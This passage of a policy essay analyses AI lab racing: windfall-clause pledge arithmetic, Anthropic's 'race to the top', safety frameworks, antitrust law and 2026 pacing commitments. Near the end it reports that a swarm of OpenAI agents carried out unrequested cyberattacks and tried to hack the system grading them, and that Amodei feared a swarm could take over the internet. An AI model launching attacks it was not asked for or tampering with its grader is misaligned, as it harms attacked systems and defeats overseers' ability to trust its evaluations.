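Suppose two labs already know their capabilities, enmity is 1 and the leader's margin is 0.6. With no pledge, the leader's safety is 0.6, and so is its expected payoff. Now suppose both labs agree that the winner will donate, and both regard donating as 40% as bad as disaster. The smallest pledge that brings full safety is

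τ = (1 − 0.6)/(1 − 0.4 × 0.6) = 0.4/0.76, or about 53%.

The leader's payoff rises to 1 − 0.53 × 0.4, or about 0.79. The leader gives away more than half the prize but still gains, because it no longer runs a 40% risk of destroying all of it.

The runner-up has no reason to cheat. To draw level with a fully safe leader, it would have to cut its own safety to 0.4, which would give it a 40% chance of a prize now worth 0.79, or about 0.32. If it stays behind, it receives none of the prize, but the leader donates 53% of it to good causes. The runner-up values that donation at 60% of its full value, which is also about 0.32.

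The leader gains more from a pledge when the race is closer. If the leader's capability is 1.0 and its rival's is 0.8, the leader's safety without a pledge is only 0.2. It would have to pledge about 87% of the prize to reach full safety, but its payoff would rise from 0.2 to 0.65.

These pledges are much larger than the ones O'Keefe and colleagues had in mind. At their rates, a firm with profits of 2% of world product would donate about 10% of its profits, which in the first example would raise the leader's safety only from 0.6 to 0.64. Even a firm whose profits equalled the entire world product would donate only about 47%. These rates might be adequate for sharing wealth, but they would do little to slow this race.

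#### Signing before anyone is ahead

Labs could also sign before they know who is ahead. At an enmity of 1 and µ = 1.5, each of two labs expects a payoff of about 0.24 from racing. If both pledged the whole prize, neither would have any reason to race, and each would expect 1 − *d*, so both would gain as long as they thought donating was less than 76% as bad as disaster. In general, the more dangerous the race, the more the labs gain by signing. Bova and colleagues warn against making a race more dangerous to encourage signing, because the negotiations might fail.

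An early pledge has to be very large because nobody knows how close the race will be, and only a pledge of the whole prize guarantees full safety whatever the margin. Labs that sign late can choose the smallest pledge that works. Bova and colleagues find that a late clause is often easier to agree on, but the legal argument favors signing early, while a windfall still looks unlikely.

They also conclude that labs would rarely want to leave a clause they had agreed to early once they learned their ranks. That seems too optimistic if the labs pledge everything. If donating is 40% as bad as disaster, a leader that has pledged everything gets a payoff of 0.6. At an enmity of 1, it would do better with no clause whenever its margin was above 0.6, which happens in 36% of two-lab races at µ = 1.5. The leader would still prefer a smaller pledge to none, unless it was far enough ahead to be fully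 safe without a clause, so the labs might be able to renegotiate.

### Would everyone sign, and would the winner pay?

Bova and colleagues assume that every competitor signs. To make signing less risky, they suggest that the clause take effect only once all have signed. No lab would then be bound by a pledge its rivals had refused, but one lab could block the arrangement by refusing to sign.

A leader might not always have to wait for the holdout. In the example with a margin of 0.6, the leader could achieve full safety by pledging two-thirds of the prize on its own. The runner-up would get 0.4 from the leader's donations if it stayed behind, the same as it could expect from overtaking. The leader's payoff would be about 0.73, less than with a joint pledge but still more than 0.6. The pledge works only if the runner-up believes the leader will pay.

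The model's weakest assumption is probably that the winner will pay. A firm that had won a prize this large might be powerful enough to disrupt any legal proceedings against it. O'Keefe and colleagues want firms to start with small payments, partly because a record of paying would make it harder for a firm to claim later that it had never meant to be bound. Clear terms would also help a court, but both measures depend on the firm obeying the court. Bova and colleagues reply that labs have a powerful incentive to find credible ways to commit, because they have so much to gain from the clause. That is a good reason for labs to want an enforceable contract, but it doesn't show that one is possible.

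If the labs doubted that the winner would pay, the clause would be weaker well before anyone won. If both labs thought the winner had only a 50% chance of paying, a 53% pledge would work like a 26% pledge, and the leader's safety in the example would rise to about 0.73 instead of 1.

The prize must also be something the winner can give away. Bova and colleagues allow the prize to be market share or economic power instead of profit, but those are harder to donate than money. If a lab's leaders mainly want to decide how the most powerful AI gets used, or strongly object to a particular rival deciding, a share of the rival's profits won't do much to reassure them. A lab also has little reason to value donations to causes that only the winner likes.

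A lab can later change a promise to share the prize, as OpenAI did. It used to cap its investors' profits, and its nonprofit had a right to everything above the cap. The 2025 restructuring removed that right, according to Not For Private Gain. In exchange, the nonprofit received a 26% stake, worth about $130 billion, and a warrant for more shares if the company's share value rises at least tenfold within 15 years. It is unclear whether the public will end up with more or less than under the old arrangement, because OpenAI has not fully disclosed the terms. Critics worry that the warrant gives the nonprofit, which is supposed to oversee safety, a financial reason to prefer speed.

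## Have rival labs raised safety standards in practice?

Anthropic competes for the lead and tries to set standards that its rivals feel they have to match. This strategy doesn't depend on a promise to help a rival or share the gains. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, calls it the "race to the top". In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he explains that he means showing that responsible practices are possible and using "market-like forces" to spread them, rather than rushing to build safe AI before others build unsafe AI.

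Amodei's main example of how Anthropic influences rival labs is recruitment. When someone joins Anthropic because of a particular practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why they did so. He says that once a few recruits have done this, those companies almost always take more interest in the practice. Customers and the media sometimes have a similar effect. Rivals can also adopt the safety techniques that Anthropic publishes, and its risk analyses can help the public oversee the industry. Anthropic also lobbies for regulation, which would bind the labs that don't respond to these other pressures.

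To produce a race to the top in the worked example, customers and recruits would have to change two of the scores, by rewarding careful labs and deserting careless ones. If a lab that is careful alone scored 2 instead of 0, and a lab that cuts safety alone scored 2 instead of 4, care would be the better choice whatever the rival did. Raising only the first score wouldn't be enough, because a lab that expected its rival to be careful would still gain by cutting safety.

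Amodei acknowledges that the strategy also has a drawback. A leading lab has more influence over its rivals, but it also speeds up the whole field. In a passage that Lawfare quotes, Anthropic calls its position "a calculated bet", reasoning that if powerful AI is coming regardless, it is better to have safety-focused labs at the frontier. If Anthropic's success makes powerful AI come sooner, its influence on other labs has to make up for that.

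The evidence about recruits comes mostly from Amodei, who has an interest in the answer and doesn't name the practices or the companies. Anthropic's commercial success is easier to confirm. In the critical essay *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) says the company is winning the AI race. That suggests a lab can spend heavily on safety and still lead, but customers may have preferred its models for reasons other than safety. As Askell and colleagues pointed out, buyers can't easily judge how safe a model is.

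### Did rivals copy Anthropic's safety framework?

In September 2023, Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy, the first safety framework from a frontier lab. It set out which safeguards the company's models would need at each level of capability. Other labs then published their own frameworks, but governments were also pressing them to do so.

| Lab | First framework | Nearby government action |
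|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | September 2023 | White House voluntary commitments, two months earlier |
| OpenAI | December 2023 | Bletchley summit in Britain, the month before |
| Google DeepMind | May 2024 | Seoul summit, days later |
| Meta | February 2025 | Paris summit, a week later |

Before the Bletchley summit, the British government asked leading labs to publish their safety policies. At the Seoul summit, 16 companies promised to publish frameworks in time for the Paris summit, so Meta was keeping a promise to governments when it published one. Labs had also agreed to some common practices before Anthropic's framework existed. In the White House's *Ensuring Safe Secure and Trustworthy AI* (2023), they committed to testing their most powerful new models for misuse and national security risks, with help from outsiders.

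The timing suggests that government pressure explains a good deal of the imitation. But the companies' promises at Seoul closely resembled what Anthropic had already done, so Anthropic may have influenced its rivals by giving governments something to copy. The nonprofit evaluator METR would share the credit, since it had promoted the same idea. *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy* (CA23, 2026) calls that strategy deeply flawed but says Anthropic has probably improved some of its competitors' safety practices. This is only a judgement, but it carries more weight coming from a critic.

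In September 2026 Amodei promised to give outside evaluators the kind of access that employees have, and METR staff began work at Anthropic in October. In November OpenAI announced agreements with four outside assessors, including METR. OpenAI may have been imitating Anthropic, but it may also have been responding to the White House, which had encouraged the whole industry to take similar steps between the two announcements.

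### What if a rival does less?

Frameworks can also allow a lab to lower its standards in response to a rival. In April 2025 OpenAI added a clause to its Preparedness Framework saying it "may adjust" its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI said it would first confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment publicly and check that the adjustment didn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It also promised to remain more protective than the rival.

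Like OpenAI's policy, Anthropic's 2024 policy allowed for lower safeguards if a rival had already created the danger, because Anthropic's own contribution to the risk would then be small. Google DeepMind's framework also notes that one lab's precautions are worth less if others don't adopt them.

This reasoning makes sense for each lab individually, because withholding dangerous help protects few people if anyone can already get it from another model. But if every lab reasons this way, the least careful one can lower everyone's standards. OpenAI's conditions limit how far it would lower its own standards, though OpenAI would decide whether it had met them.

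In February 2026, Anthropic dropped the unilateral commitment in its original framework to pause if its models' capabilities outran its safeguards, whatever its rivals were doing. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told *Time* that it wouldn't help anyone for Anthropic to stop alone if competitors were racing ahead. According to *Time*, Anthropic would still delay development if it believed both that it was leading the race and that the risk of catastrophe was significant.

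That condition resembles the 2013 race model, in which only a lab with a large lead can be fully safe and still win. Like OpenAI's assist clause, the condition might never apply in a very close race.

The physicist Max Tegmark heads the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for limits on AI. He told TechCrunch that month that the labs had lobbied against binding rules while promising to regulate themselves, and that AI in America faced less regulation than sandwiches. In November he signed a statement organised by the Center for AI Safety that says Anthropic is "not a safe AI company". The organisers accuse Anthropic of warning against self-improving AI while racing to build it first. They had collected over 1,000 signatures by 24 November.

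Amodei answers such criticism by saying that Anthropic has often given up revenue or much of its lead for its mission. He thinks a general pause is neither feasible nor desirable, partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first. Much of the disagreement is about what the other labs would have done if Anthropic had never existed, which neither side can observe.

### The Frontier Model Forum

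Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum, a nonprofit industry body, in July 2023, days after they signed the White House commitments. Amazon and Meta joined in 2024. The Forum publishes reports on topics such as how to test for dangerous capabilities and what a safety framework should contain. It has also helped fund outside safety research.

In March 2025 the Forum announced that all six members had agreed to share information about flaws in models, such as ways to get around their safeguards; threats from people trying to steal models or tamper with them; and capabilities that could do great harm, such as helping someone make a biological weapon.

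Each lab benefits from learning about an attack before it becomes a target, and sharing that information gives rivals little competitive advantage. This kind of sharing is the easy part of cooperation because it doesn't require any lab to slow down. The Forum can't make a member adopt a safeguard or delay a model, and it has no authority over labs outside it. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, was not among the six.

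### What antitrust law allows

Rival labs that went further and agreed to slow down might break American antitrust law, which forbids competitors to make agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts treat some agreements, such as those to fix prices or limit output, as illegal whatever the reason for them. They judge most others by their effect on competition. A pact to hold back new models could look like an agreement to limit output.

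Safety is a weak defence under US antitrust law. An engineers' society banned its members from bidding against each other on price, arguing that cheap engineering would be dangerous. The Supreme Court rejected that argument in 1978 because Congress had already decided in favour of competition.

Joint research can also hide an agreement to restrain competition. In 1969 the Justice Department accused the major American carmakers of conspiring to delay pollution controls they were developing jointly. The carmakers settled without admitting guilt. AI labs that agreed to a delay would be holding back a possible danger rather than a remedy for one, but after the engineers' case they couldn't count on a court to accept that distinction.

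Antitrust law lets any lab slow down by itself, and it still leaves rivals plenty of room to cooperate. Labs can publish safety research, and in 2014 the American antitrust agencies said that companies could generally share information about cyber threats without breaking the law. Rivals can also develop common tests and technical standards, provided they don't use them to shut out competitors or to agree on prices or release dates.

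Labs can also lobby together for legislation, even if it would restrict competition. If Congress required every lab to wait, the labs would be obeying a law instead of making a pact. This is one reason labs that want a slower pace have turned to the government.

### The joint steps of 2026

The first public step came on 28 July, when 1,134 employees of frontier AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI research (Stan, 2026, *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*). The number of signers later rose to 1,171, including Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI.

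*Pacing the Frontier* (2026) says that each company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down unilaterally. Leo Gao, who works at OpenAI and signed the statement, adds that no actor is willing to stop alone. People who sign such a statement think they are trapped and want help getting out, so they aren't assuming that one side can gain only at another's expense. But they asked only for the means to slow down, and nobody committed to using them.

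Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, went further on 12 September. He argued that AI had been advancing much faster since the summer because it was helping to build its own successors. He was also alarmed that a swarm of OpenAI's agents had carried out unrequested cyberattacks and tried to hack the system grading them. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm that behaved just as badly could take over the entire internet.

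Amodei proposed three steps. Labs would admit embedded evaluators, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress, and governments would then seek a global agreement. Anthropic committed only to the first step. Amodei noted that some coordination between companies would be "legally challenging" without government support.

Berkowitz (2026) reports in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* that the four biggest labs had endorsed a slower pace within nine hours. Sam Altman, Demis Hassabis and Elon Musk all backed the call. Their endorsements committed them to little, since none of them had to slow down unless the others did. The endorsements could still be useful if labs race mainly because they distrust each other.

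#### A standards body

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had already been discussing a joint standards body, according to The Information's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Quietly Discussed an AI Safety Standards Body*. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, reportedly advised President Trump against it (Gold (2026), *Top AI companies have discussed creating their own standards body*). OpenAI confirmed on 15 September that the three companies were working on the body.

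*Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) reports that the labs at first wanted federal oversight but now plan to set up the authority themselves. Their model is FINRA, American stockbrokers' self-regulatory body, which can fine and expel its members. FINRA works because brokers who deal with the public generally have to join and a federal agency supervises it. A lab that disliked the new authority's rules could presumably refuse to join. Without government supervision, the authority would also be more exposed to antitrust claims.

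The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that the three companies hoped to launch the group by the end of 2026 or early in 2027. In early December, the group still appeared to be only a plan.

#### The White House commitment

On 29 September, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House's Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities. It is also called the White House Accord on Super Intelligence (Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *AISN #83*). The commitment covers internal controls, independent audits and oversight by company boards (Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*).

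More labs, including Meta, signed the White House safety commitments than were planning the standards authority. But the commitments are voluntary, and the headline of Duball's article, *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, describes their force fairly well. A company that broke them would risk embarrassment and perhaps the government's displeasure, but not a fine.

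#### Anthropic's proposals to Congress

In October Politico published a draft AI bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. In *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, Hashim (2026) judged the draft much weaker than the FRONTIER Act, a bill already before Congress, and thought it might even make stopping the release of a dangerous model legally harder. This matters for the race to the top because Anthropic has long argued that leading in AI gives it influence over policy that it can use to get tougher rules.

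Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, replied that the draft left out some things the company wanted. *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes his explanation that some of Amodei's ideas on pacing were too new to have been turned into legal language. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Anthropic then said it would revise the bill.

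Amodei's second essay, published on 30 November, outlined stronger legislation. Labs would have to assess the risks whenever they began training a new frontier model or using one internally. They would also have to accept outside testing and embedded evaluators, and the government could block risky training. After training a new frontier model, a lab would wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using it to help build the next one.

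*Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) reports that OpenAI and Google DeepMind asked for strict limits on the same day as Anthropic. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei's plan "regulatory capture". The usual fear about regulatory capture is that established companies will help write rules that protect them from competition.

Parts of the plan would favour large labs, which can more easily afford audits and evaluators. The waiting period is harder to explain as self-interest, because it hurts a lab most when its newest model is better than anyone else's. But the leading lab might accept that disadvantage if the rules also made it harder for others to catch up. In early December the plan was still an outline, and Congress had not made it law.

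### Has any lab slowed down?

Anthropic says it has raised its safety standards. It postponed pretraining, the first and largest stage of building a model, by at least six weeks, from November to January. It is using the time to improve its next model's alignment and protect it from theft, and will wait longer if it isn't satisfied by then. It has also paused the general release of new frontier models until it can detect misuse better, and is moving more than 100 technical staff to safety and security work, according to *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026).

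Anthropic made these sacrifices although no law or pact required them and it had dropped its pause commitment in February. Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American labs are rarely more than a few months apart.

Anthropic will also wait 14 days before using a new frontier model for research on improving later ones, far less than the 60 to 90 days Amodei wants the law to require. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026) attributes the gap to competition and pressure from investors. Amodei calls the 14 days an experiment and may extend it. Still, the gap gives a rough idea of how much more caution a lab will support when its rivals have to match it.

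In *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, Gould and Bostock (2026) estimate the effect of waiting periods using a model of how AI might speed up its own development. In that model, a 14-day wait delays superintelligence by 37 days and a 60-day wait by 126 days. The delays are short because researchers can keep using the previous AI model, which is only slightly worse. Amodei had hoped that pacing might provide an extra year or two.

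Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, welcomes the essay but thinks that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown. The American lead over China is much shorter than that, so he thinks an international agreement is probably necessary.

It is too early to tell whether Anthropic's rivals will follow. Neither OpenAI nor Google DeepMind appears to have announced a comparable delay. Constantin reports that, the day before Amodei's essay, Google DeepMind credited self-improvement for a leap in the performance of its Gemini models.
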